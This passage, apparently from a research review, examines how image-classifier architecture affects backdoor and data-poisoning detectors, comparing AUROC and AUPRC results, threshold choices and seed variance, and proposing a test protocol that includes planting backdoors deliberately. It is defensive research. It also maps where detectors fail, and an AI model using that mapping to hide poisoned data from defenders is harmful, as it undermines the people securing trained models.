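The object-detection round of February 2023 (Round 13) shows how much the selection of detectors can matter. Only one team met the default threshold, so the evaluators relaxed it to admit five weaker detectors from two other teams. These were about three times as sensitive to model properties overall. Even with them included, the effect of architecture stayed within 2 points, so selection can't be the only reason the effect is small.

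An average effect of 2 points can also hide a serious failure on an uncommon architecture. Suppose a detector is 90% accurate on architectures that make up 95% of the models, and 70% accurate on one that makes up the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is 89%. Knowing the architecture changes the expected accuracy by 1 point for most models and by 19 points for the rare ones, which averages to 1.9 points. By TrojAI's standard, this detector would count as insensitive to architecture, although its error rate is three times as high on the rare one.

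## Could tuning, chance or the choice of metric explain the differences?

Tuning, chance and the choice of metric can account for some of the differences, but probably not the largest ones. A badly placed threshold can't change an AUROC. Chance could explain the small average gaps between networks for STRIP and ABL, but is very unlikely to explain the gaps of 38 and 57 points for Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. Training and detector settings are harder to rule out, because Huang and colleagues used the same ones for every network. The differences remain when measured by AUPRC, and even the detectors that looked stable then depend noticeably on the architecture.

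### Thresholds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a threshold that works on one network can flag everything on another without lowering the AUROC, as in the earlier example with ResNets and MobileNets. In practice, the best threshold can vary a lot between networks. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) used four networks trained on CIFAR-10 to test whether two detectors could tell if a training set was poisoned. Activation Clustering raises an alarm if the silhouette score of any class exceeds a threshold. Cluster impurity, an earlier method by the same researchers, groups the images in each class by their features and raises an alarm if blurring the images in a group changes many of their predictions.

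For each network, they chose thresholds that gave no false alarms on six clean models:

| Network | Activation Clustering | Cluster impurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Compact ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| DenseNet | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The two ResNets have the same layers, but the wide one has 64 to 512 filters per layer and the compact one only 16 to 64. The six clean wide ResNets had maximum silhouette scores between 0.35 and 0.51, so the compact network's threshold would have raised a false alarm on every one. With the higher threshold used on the wide ResNet, Activation Clustering missed more than half of the 18 attacks, even though poisoned and clean features were easier to tell apart there than on the compact ResNet or MobileNetV2.

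Changing the threshold cannot fix cluster impurity's failure on three of the networks, where it put the whole target class in one group and detected none of the attacks. The method chooses the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes every extra parameter. With 512 features, describing one more group takes about 132,000 parameters. For a class of 5,600 images, the log-likelihood would then have to rise by about 100 per image to justify a second group. With the compact ResNet's 64 features, a rise of about 1.7 is enough.

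Thresholds could therefore explain some differences in true and false positive rates, including some of those that Yuan and colleagues found between PreActResNet-18 and VGG19-BN. Thresholds can't explain the AUROC differences that Huang and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues also tried one threshold rule on every network, and it worked poorly for Spectral Signatures. Against BadNets on PreActResNet-101, the detector had an AUROC of 97.9% on new test images, but at the rule's threshold it flagged 73% of the clean images along with all the poisoned ones.

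### AUROC and AUPRC

The next table compares the two metrics' averages over the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks, calculated from the scores Huang and colleagues report. Each gap is the highest network average minus the lowest.

| Detector | Gap in AUROC | Gap in AUPRC | Lowest average AUPRC | Highest average AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Clustering | 38 | 77 | 7 (VGG-16) | 84 (ResNet-18) |
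| Spectral Signatures | 57 | 67 | 4 (VGG-16) | 71 (ResNet-18) |
| CD-L | 9 | 39 | 52 (PreActResNet-101) | 91 (ResNet-18) |
| CD-F | 10 | 33 | 39 (PreActResNet-101) | 72 (ResNet-18) |
| STRIP | 4 | 20 | 25 (VGG-16) | 44 (GoogLeNet) |
| ABL | 5 | 15 | 27 (MobileNetV2) | 41 (GoogLeNet) |

The gap for CD-L, the logit version of Cognitive Distillation, is more than four times as large by AUPRC as by AUROC. Its AUROC averages at least 90% on every network, but that doesn't show how many clean images it ranks among the most suspicious on PreActResNet-101. The detectors that search hidden features still vary the most, but the others vary more than their AUROC suggests.

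AUPRC depends mostly on the samples a detector ranks as most suspicious. A drop in AUROC from 99% to 95% can greatly reduce precision, while a drop from 50% to 35% hardly changes it because precision is already close to the poisoning rate. For example, Spectral Signatures has an average AUROC of 51% on MobileNetV2 and 35% on VGG-16, but its average AUPRC is low on both, at 6% and 4%.

A single metric can be misleading, as two results for CD-L show. Against Blend on GoogLeNet, CD-L has a mediocre AUROC of 73.7%, but its AUPRC is 9.3%, less than twice what guessing would give. Against BadNets on traffic signs with ResNet-18, its AUROC is 97.4% but its AUPRC is only 44.9%.

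A simple ranking would produce both traffic-sign scores. The dataset has about 1,960 poisoned images and 37,249 clean ones. If 987 clean images, or 2.65%, ranked above all the poisoned images and the rest ranked below them, the AUROC would be 97.35%. The AUPRC would be

$$\frac{1}{1960}\sum_{i=1}^{1960}\frac{i}{987+i}\approx 44.9\%$$

Other rankings could give the same two numbers, but the close match suggests that one block of clean images causes most of the detector's errors. These might be images of signs that the network can recognize from very few pixels. Inspecting the highest-ranked images would confirm this or rule it out.

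AUPRC is hard to compare across studies because it depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned images and flags 5% of clean ones. At a 5% poisoning rate, 49% of the images it flags on CIFAR-10 are poisoned. At the 0.3% rate used in most of the *Prompting the Unseen* experiments, only 5% are. The detector's AUROC could be the same in both cases.

Neither metric measures whether the backdoor survives after the defender removes the flagged images and retrains. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Spectral Signatures removed 86% of the images with an L-shaped trigger on the wide ResNet and 87% of those with a square trigger on the compact one. Each training set still contained 80 to 90 poisoned images. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was 53% for the L-shaped trigger and 1% for the square one.

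### Training and detector settings

Huang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs without data augmentation, which may have suited some networks better than others. Their MobileNetV2 models reached only 84% to 87% clean accuracy, whereas Xiang and colleagues, who used augmentation and trained for 100 epochs, reached about 93% on clean MobileNetV2 models. Better-trained MobileNetV2 models might have given Huang and colleagues different detection results.

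The detectors' settings were also the same for every network, including the choice of layer, Cognitive Distillation's mask penalties and the 20 epochs over which ABL averages the loss. If a network fits nearly all its training data within five epochs, the other 15 add little information about which images it learned first.

A study of models that process source code gives an idea of how much tuning can matter. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, tried 28 settings of Spectral Signatures in each of nine attack scenarios. They varied three things:

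- the number of singular vectors used for scoring, from 1 to 50
- the model that supplied the features
- the share of the data removed, either 10% or 15%

In six of the nine scenarios, the usual settings weren't the best, and the best ones lowered the ASR after retraining by another 42 percentage points on average. In one case, the ASR was 100% with the usual settings and 4.3% with the best ones. Le and colleagues found the best settings by checking the final ASR. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, so tuning would probably help less in practice. Still, the gaps between settings are comparable to those between image networks.

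The experiments by Xiang and colleagues are the best evidence that poor tuning isn't the whole explanation. They told Spectral Signatures which class the attacker had targeted and had it remove 1,000 images from that class, nearly twice the number of poisoned ones. They also gave Activation Clustering the target class and removed the smaller of its two clusters, so neither method needed an alarm threshold. The table shows averages over six faint triggers, each added to 200 images from each of three classes:

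| Network | Spectral Signatures, poisoned images found (%) | Activation Clustering, poisoned images found (%) | Activation Clustering, clean target-class images flagged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 91 | 93 | 5 |
| DenseNet | 65 | 75 | 23 |
| Compact ResNet-18 | 48 | 75 | 29 |
| MobileNetV2 | 30 | 65 | 25 |

The two ResNets had the same layers and training schedule, and their clean accuracy differed by only about one point, but Spectral Signatures found almost twice as many poisoned images on the wide one. The number of filters can evidently matter a lot within one design, even though width didn't explain the differences between the five networks. Weak backdoors are an unlikely cause, since the ASR was above 90% for every trigger on all four networks. But Xiang and colleagues measured the ASR on separate models trained with augmentation, not on the models they used for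 detection.

### How did the first study score Spectral Signatures?

Spectral Signatures scores each class separately, but an AUROC over the whole training set compares images from all ten classes. Suppose the poisoned images score 9 and the clean images in the same class score 1. In three other classes, the clean images vary more and score 16, and in the remaining six they score 1. The detector ranks every poisoned image above every clean image in the target class, but its AUROC over all ten classes is only 70%. Dividing each score by the average for its class would raise it to 100%.

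The public code doesn't fully show which scores the study used. The README of *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"* credits the original Spectral Signatures code but doesn't specify whether the AUROC script treats each class separately, squares the projections or rescales the scores.

One of the study's results for test images is also inconsistent. Against BadNets on ResNet-18, Spectral Signatures flagged 93.8% of poisoned images and 79.1% of clean ones. If it flags high scores, the poisoned image must score higher in at least 93.8% × 20.9%, or 19.6%, of all pairs of one poisoned and one clean image. Yet the reported AUROC, which measures that share, is 10.7%. The ResNet-18 numbers would fit if the detector flagged low scores instead, but those for VGG-16 no longer would. The apparent drop from 99.5% on training images to 10.7% on test images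 may therefore be partly an error.

Different scoring could change many individual results, perhaps by tens of points. It is unlikely to remove the effect of architecture, because Xiang and colleagues supplied the target class and still found large differences. On MobileNetV2, Spectral Signatures found only 1%, 3% and 8% of the poisoned images for three of the six triggers. Removing 1,000 images at random from the target class would have found about 18%, so for these triggers the method tended to rank poisoned images as less suspicious than clean ones.

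### Chance

Training the same network twice on the same data gives different weights, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Huang and colleagues report one score for each combination of network, attack and detector, with no error bars. Nobody seems to have published a study that trains several architectures repeatedly and reports how much each detector's AUROC varies from run to run.

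*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how visible backdoors are to defenders, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. Its measures of how visible the backdoor is in the hidden features typically varied by only 1.4% to 6.9%. The ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for BadNets and Blend, but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for WaNet.

Small changes in the features can still cause large changes in detection. In the earlier airplane example, the variance along the direction that separates the poison was 2.5. If the largest clean variance were 2.4, a 5% rise would bring it to 2.52, and Spectral Signatures would switch to the wrong direction.

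Repeated tests of detectors do show this kind of jump. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeated its tests with five seeds. On CIFAR-10, two runs flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images, and the other three flagged none. On chest X-rays, clustering found at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run, with no false positives.

The ResNet-20 results from Qi and colleagues, averaged over three runs, suggest even larger jumps between runs. Activation Clustering found 33.3% of the poisoned images in the clean-label attack, and SCAn found 66.7%. The simplest explanation is that Activation Clustering found every poisoned image in one run, SCAn did so in two, and each found none in its remaining runs. If so, a single run could show either detector finding all of the poisoned images or none of them.

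A difference based on one pair of models, such as the 78-point gap between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 for Spectral Signatures against BadNets, is therefore uncertain. Averages over the 11 attacks are more reliable because each attack requires training a new network, which makes the attacks somewhat like repeated runs. The next table compares the networks with the highest and lowest average AUROC for each detector. The 95% interval is based on how much the gap between these two networks varies across attacks.

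| Detector | Networks compared | Average gap | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral Signatures | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 57 | 40 to 75 |
| Activation Clustering | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 38 | 27 to 50 |
| CD-F | ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-101 | 10 | 4 to 17 |
| CD-L | ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-101 | 9 | 3 to 15 |
| ABL | GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2 | 5 | −2 to 12 |
| STRIP | MobileNetV2 and VGG-16 | 4 | −1 to 9 |

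Chance alone could produce the gaps for STRIP and ABL. The two Cognitive Distillation gaps are probably real but less certain than they look in the table, because picking the best and worst of five networks after seeing the results exaggerates small differences. The first two gaps in the table are far too large for this to matter.

The two ResNets tested by Xiang and colleagues give similar evidence. Spectral Signatures found more poisoned images on the wide ResNet than on the other in all 18 attacks. If it worked equally well on both networks, the chance of this would be about 1 in 260,000, the same as getting 18 heads in a row.

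Both calculations assume that the training runs were independent. If every VGG-16 started from the same random weights, for example, an unlucky start could have affected all 11 attacks. The silhouette scores of clean models are some evidence against this explanation. The lowest of the six scores on the wide ResNet was 0.35, while the highest on any of the other three architectures was 0.29. The difference between these architectures in silhouette score was therefore larger than the variation between runs.

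### Separating architecture from chance

A better test would create several poisoned datasets for each attack, train every architecture on all of them with new random seeds, and report every score. These invented AUROC values (%) show what five runs can reveal:

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 92 | 96 | 94 | 98 | 90 | 94 |
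| B | 55 | 75 | 65 | 85 | 45 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 50 | 70 |

A researcher who trained each network once might get 90 for A, 85 for B and 50 for C, and conclude that B is nearly as good as A and much better than C. Over all five runs, C averages 5 points higher than B, but that gap has a standard error of 10, so the data can't show which of them is better. The gap between A and B is 29 points with a standard error of about 7, which is hard to attribute to chance.

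In the same data, the average variance between runs of the same network is 170. The variance of the three network averages is 240, but chance contributes about 170/5 = 34 of that, leaving 206 for architecture. Architecture therefore accounts for 206/(206 + 170), or about 55%, of the variation between single runs.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the detector's results vary between runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about five runs per network give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. For B and C, whose standard deviation is 16 points, the same chance requires about 40 runs per network.

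Training every combination of network and attack in the CIFAR-10 comparison five times would require 275 models instead of 55. The ArcGen experiments on model detectors used far more than 275.

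## How can a benchmark on one architecture mislead?

A benchmark that uses only one architecture can rank detectors in the wrong order for anyone who runs a different network. On ResNet-18, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures have average AUROCs of 95.4% and 92.3%, compared with 79.9% for STRIP. On VGG-16, STRIP averages 77.1%, higher than Activation Clustering at 57.3% and Spectral Signatures at 34.8%. Averaging over several networks doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average may not match a detector's performance on any network that people use.

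### The ranking reverses

These averages cover the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks in the study by Huang and colleagues, and the reversal occurs on most of them individually. On ResNet-18, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures each beat STRIP on every attack except the clean-label one. On VGG-16, STRIP beats Activation Clustering on nine attacks and Spectral Signatures on all 11.

Weak backdoors don't explain the gap between networks, because much of the gap remains when we keep only the nine attacks with an attack success rate of at least 95% on all five networks. On those nine, Activation Clustering averages 96% on ResNet-18 and 56% on VGG-16, Spectral Signatures averages 97% and 33%, and STRIP averages 78% and 75%.

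The next table ranks six detectors by average AUROC on each network:

| Detector | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | PreActResNet-101 | GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CD-L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CD-F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Activation Clustering | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Spectral Signatures | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ABL | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| STRIP | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The detectors rank in the same order on VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and PreActResNet-101. Spectral Signatures ranks last on every network except ResNet-18. Someone who tested only on ResNet-18 might conclude that hidden features are better than predictions for detecting poison, but results on three of the other four networks would contradict that.

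Some neighboring ranks are nearly tied. On ResNet-18, CD-F leads Activation Clustering by only 0.2 points. CD-L ranks first on all of these networks, so a test on any one of them would have picked it. But the researchers developed CD-L and chose its settings themselves, while they kept the original settings for Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The detector rankings on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 agree on 11 of the 15 pairs and disagree on 4, so tau is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47.

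Rankings of attacks can also change with the architecture. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* ranks eight attacks by how visible they are in the hidden features. Tau is 0.73 between the rankings on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but only 0.35 between those on ResNet-18 and ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. Some of that disagreement probably comes from attacks such as WaNet, which worked much less well on the transformer and so were less visible in its features. Someone who builds a benchmark on one network could therefore also pick the wrong attacks as hard cases.

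### Why an average over networks can mislead too

Over all five networks, STRIP averages 79.8% and Activation Clustering 78.4%. This looks like a tie, but the two detectors aren't close on most of the networks:

| Network | STRIP's lead over Activation Clustering (points) |
| --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 19.8 |
| PreActResNet-101 | 10.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5.7 |
| GoogLeNet | −13.7 |
| ResNet-18 | −15.5 |

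Someone who treats Activation Clustering and STRIP as equal could lose 20 points by choosing Activation Clustering for VGG-16, or 15 points by choosing STRIP for ResNet-18.

The average also depends on which networks the researchers included. Activation Clustering would lead STRIP by 83.7% to 80.5% without VGG-16, but STRIP would lead by 79.7% to 74.5% without GoogLeNet.

Averages can also hide variation between attacks. Huang and colleagues describe Activation Clustering as "fairly stable across different attacks". This fits its CIFAR-10 averages over the five networks, which range from 70% to 89%, but the individual scores range from 38% to almost 100%.

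### How narrow are the usual tests?

In their 2025 survey of 183 defense papers, Abad and colleagues found that most papers tested one to three types of model, and that ResNets were the most common. They counted each family as one type, so ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet and PreActResNet are all the same type. By that count, the five networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison cover four types.

A defense developed mainly on ResNets may come to rely on features of that design, such as its residual blocks. ASSET may be an example, since its results differ greatly between ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18.

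The choice of datasets is narrow too. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet (1,000 classes). Good results in most published tests may therefore show only that a defense works on small images and a ResNet.

Even broader platforms don't always show how architecture affects defenses. Pang and colleagues compared attacks on VGG, ResNet and DenseNet in 2020, but their main defense tables give only one figure for each pair of attack and defense.

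### Tests on four architectures

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used five attacks and kept each defense's default settings. Most of these experiments measure whether a defense removes the backdoor, not whether it detects poisoned images.

On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace shows the clearest difference between architectures. This defense tries to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network during training and then replaces that part. It left an average attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121 but about 51% on ViT-B/16.

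Without any defense, the mean ASR over the five attacks was similar on the two networks, at 75% and 77%, so a difference in average attack strength doesn't explain the result. But the attacks that worked were different:

| Attack | ASR on DenseNet-121 (%) | ASR on ViT-B/16 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvDoor | 100 | 96 |
| BadNets | 99 | 99 |
| Blend | 50 | 99 |
| Narcissus | 82 | 47 |
| WaNet | 45 | 46 |

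Narcissus is a clean-label attack, and AdvDoor uses an adversarial pattern as its trigger. If Trap and Replace handles Narcissus better than it handles Blend, part of the gap could come from differences between the attacks.

The transformer also had a clean accuracy of 91%, compared with 72% to 79% for the other three networks. Accuracy that high on CIFAR-100 usually requires pretraining on a much larger dataset, so the comparison may partly reflect the difference between a pretrained network and networks trained from scratch.

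How hard the transformer was to defend depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, many defenses did worse on it than on any other network. On ImageNet, it was the network where MetaSift, a defense that tries to find a clean subset of the training data, gave the most usable result. MetaSift kept clean accuracy high and brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero.

In a smaller test that measured detection, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran three model detectors on them, including Neural Cleanse. On average, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures. With ten models, one or two extra detections could easily be chance, and because the test included only poisoned models, it can't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. The result is weak evidence that detectors work better on ResNets, although it is what one would expect if researchers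 develop detectors on ResNets.

### Detectors for any architecture

One response is to design defenses that don't depend on the architecture, which Abad and colleagues list as an open challenge. Some defenses, including ArcGen and those that use CLIP, are already designed with this goal.

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a training defense that its developers call architecture-agnostic. They replaced its usual ResNet-18 with VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, and the attack success rate was close to zero each time, compared with 100% without a defense. Testing four networks, including a transformer, provides better evidence than testing ResNet-18 alone, but it can't establish that the defense works on every architecture. The test also measures backdoor removal rather than detection.

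Generality also limits what a detector can use. A detector that has to work on both a VGG and a transformer can't use attention, because VGG has none.

### Detectors for one family

The other response is to build a detector for one family and use what is special about it. Researchers began doing this for vision transformers in 2022. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that a method for explaining predictions highlighted the trigger patch well in transformers but not in convolutional networks. Its defense uses this method to find and cover the suspicious region, then classifies the image again. This lowered the ASR, but also lowered clean accuracy and doubled the work per image. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) instead uses the fact that manipulating an image's patches affects a transformer's predictions differently for clean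 and triggered images.

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a vision transformer's attention weights directly. (This is a different team from the one that developed Cognitive Distillation.) A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a vector called a token. An extra token, the CLS token, collects information about the whole image. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much weight the CLS token gives to every patch.

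On a clean image, different heads tend to focus on different places. A patch trigger can pull nearly all of them to the same spot. A trigger blended into the whole image affects them unevenly, so that some heads spread their attention widely while others concentrate it. DetectViT has one score for each pattern:

$$S_{\text{cons}}=\max_{\ell}\;\text{mean}_{h<h'}\cos\big(a^{(\ell,h)},a^{(\ell,h')}\big),\qquad S_{\text{var}}=\max_{\ell}\;\text{Var}_h\,H\big(a^{(\ell,h)}\big)$$

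Here a is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the patches, scaled to sum to 1, and H is its entropy. Suppose a clean image of a frog has four patches. One head puts 70% of its attention on the eye and 10% on each other patch, and a second head puts 70% on the leg and 10% on each other patch. Their cosine similarity is 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. If the grid draws 70% of both heads' attention to its corner, leaving 10% on each other patch, the similarity rises to 1.

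For the second score, suppose a blended trigger makes one head spread its attention evenly, with an entropy of 2 bits, while the other keeps 70% of its attention in one place, with an entropy of 1.36 bits. The variance between the two entropies rises from 0 to about 0.10. DetectViT flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its mean on a small set of clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset.

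Huang, Li and colleagues compared it with older detectors on vision transformers. TeCo and Scale-Up watch how predictions change when they degrade an image or scale up its pixel values. PatchProc is the 2022 patch-processing method, and DeDe looks for unusual features with a trained decoder. The table gives AUROC (%) for six of the nine attacks:

| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | Low-Frequency | Label-Consistent | Blended-Optimized |
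| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCo | 63 | 51 | 89 | 52 | 57 | 42 |
| Scale-Up | 81 | 74 | 66 | 95 | 88 | 91 |
| PatchProc | 89 | 85 | 82 | 87 | 47 | 85 |
| DeDe | 78 | 72 | 69 | 0 | 83 | 81 |
| DetectViT | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 |

DetectViT is clearly the best of these detectors on transformers, but the results don't show that the older ones fail because the network is a transformer. The researchers didn't run them on a convolutional network for comparison, and BadViT and TrojViT are attacks designed to exploit attention. The trigger alone can evidently change a detector's score by a large amount. BadCLIP and Blended-Optimized use the same transformer and test set, yet Scale-Up scores 66% on one and 91% on the other, while TeCo drops from 89% to 42%.

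DeDe's score of 0% on Low-Frequency means that it ranked clean and triggered inputs almost perfectly in reverse. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger leaves the features almost indistinguishable from clean ones, but that would give a score near 50%.

Huang, Li and colleagues didn't test Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures or STRIP on these transformers. More broadly, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites results from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, to support the claim that defenses which work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on vision transformers.

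A detector designed for one family of architectures may not work on every model in that family. DetectViT needs a CLS token, which some transformers, such as Swin, don't have. Its three-standard-deviation threshold should flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images if their scores follow a bell curve, but it flagged 5.9% on the TrojViT model. The rate reached 20% when the researchers set the threshold with 64 photographs of food.

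This narrowness may not matter to a defender who already knows the architecture. Abad and colleagues note that specialized defenses are often more reliable in industry, and recommend combining them with general ones. A specialized detector still needs testing on several members of its architecture family, for the same reason a general one needs testing on several families.

### The case for one standard network

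Testing on a single network requires much less computation than testing on several. The experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful runs, or about an hour and a half per run, not counting failures and repeats. If every new paper had to cover four architectures, small research groups might be unable to publish.

If every paper uses ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, readers can also compare detectors across papers without wondering whether the network caused a difference in results.

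The best argument for benchmarking on one architecture is that the defender can sometimes choose which network to run the detector on. Because the poison is in the training data, a company that wants to deploy a VGG-16 could first train a ResNet-18 on the same data, use it to find the poisoned images, and train the VGG-16 on the rest. A benchmark on ResNet-18 then measures the detection performance that matters to this company, even if the detector fails on VGG-16.

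This argument holds for screening training data, but not for someone who receives a finished model or wants to filter new images by watching how the deployed network responds. The screening network also has to learn the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, Blend had an average ASR of 99% on ViT-B/16 but 37% on VGG-19, so a defender who used VGG-19 to screen data for the transformer might miss poison that would work well after deployment. None of the image studies that compare architectures tests screening data with one network and deploying another.

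A detector can also perform worse on ResNet-18 than on another network. On traffic signs, Spectral Signatures has an AUROC of 65% on ResNet-18 and 82% on MobileNetV2.

Researchers can often test more networks without training more models by running fewer attacks. With about 55 models, they can test 11 attacks on one network with five seeds each, or six attacks on three networks with three seeds each. The second design gives less detail about each network, but only it can reveal a reversal between networks. Comparability is a good reason to include ResNet-18 in every test, but it doesn't justify leaving out other networks. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results so that researchers don't have to repeat old experiments.

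### A test protocol

A test that supports claims about more than one architecture could follow these steps:

1. Choose networks from different families, for example VGG-16, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 count as one family. Record whether each network was pretrained, and keep this the same for all of them if possible.
2. Match the attack success rates. A reasonable rule is at least 95% on every network, with no more than five points between them. Try longer training before raising the poisoning rate, which itself affects several detectors. If an attack still fails on one network, report that result separately.
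3. Fix the detector's settings before the final test. Tune them on networks and attacks that the final test doesn't include, and spend the same effort on every detector. A rule that adapts to each network is fine if a real defender could apply it, such as choosing a layer from clean images alone.
4. Train each combination with several random seeds, at least five if the budget allows, and publish every score.
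5. Report results for each architecture, including AUPRC and the false positive rate at the chosen threshold, and state the worst case next to the average.
6. If the detector learns from example networks, hold out whole families. As ArcGen's results suggest, holding out one network while training on a close relative makes the test too easy.

The fifth step can change how a detector looks. The next table applies it to the AUROC values (%) that Huang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10:

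| Detector | Average over five networks | Average on its worst network | Worst single result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CD-L | 96 | 90 | 74 |
| CD-F | 91 | 85 | 67 |
| ABL | 84 | 82 | 38 |
| STRIP | 80 | 77 | 39 |
| Activation Clustering | 78 | 57 | 38 |
| Spectral Signatures | 62 | 35 | 7 |

STRIP and Activation Clustering are almost tied in the first column but 20 points apart in the second. The last column comes from single training runs, so bad luck probably exaggerates it. With several seeds, one would average each combination's runs before looking for the worst combination.

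Consistent results across settings don't make a defense good. Abad and colleagues measured how much the ASR remaining after each defense varied between datasets, and two of the three most consistent defenses, I-BAU and Trap and Replace, ruined clean accuracy on ImageNet.

### What to check if you run one network

A practitioner who uses one network can start by looking for a published result on the same architecture, with similar data and the same task, whether that is screening training images or filtering new ones. They don't need to know which detector is best on average.

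If there is no such result, the practitioner can plant a backdoor on purpose. This takes a copy of the training data and the usual training procedure:

- Add a known trigger to a small share of the images, change their labels, and train the network. Do this separately for a patch, a blended image and a warp, and include at least one clean-label attack.
- Confirm that the backdoor works, then check how many of the planted images the detector finds.
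- Run the detector on models without a planted backdoor to see how many images it flags anyway, and set the threshold from these models.
- Repeat the training with a few seeds, because one good result could be luck.

A detector that misses the planted images is unlikely to be reliable against a similar attack on that network. If it finds them, the result applies only to triggers like the ones planted, and a real attacker may use a different kind.

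A second detector that uses different evidence can cover some of the gaps, as STRIP would for CD-L against BadNets on PreActResNet-101. But flagging every image that either detector flags also combines their false positives, so practitioners should check the overall false positive rate.

Someone who receives a finished model can test a model detector on clean and backdoored models they train themselves, using the same architecture and similar public data, since they can't retrain the supplied model with a planted trigger. They should train these models as thoroughly as the supplier did, because MNTD, for example, misclassified well-trained clean models as backdoored.
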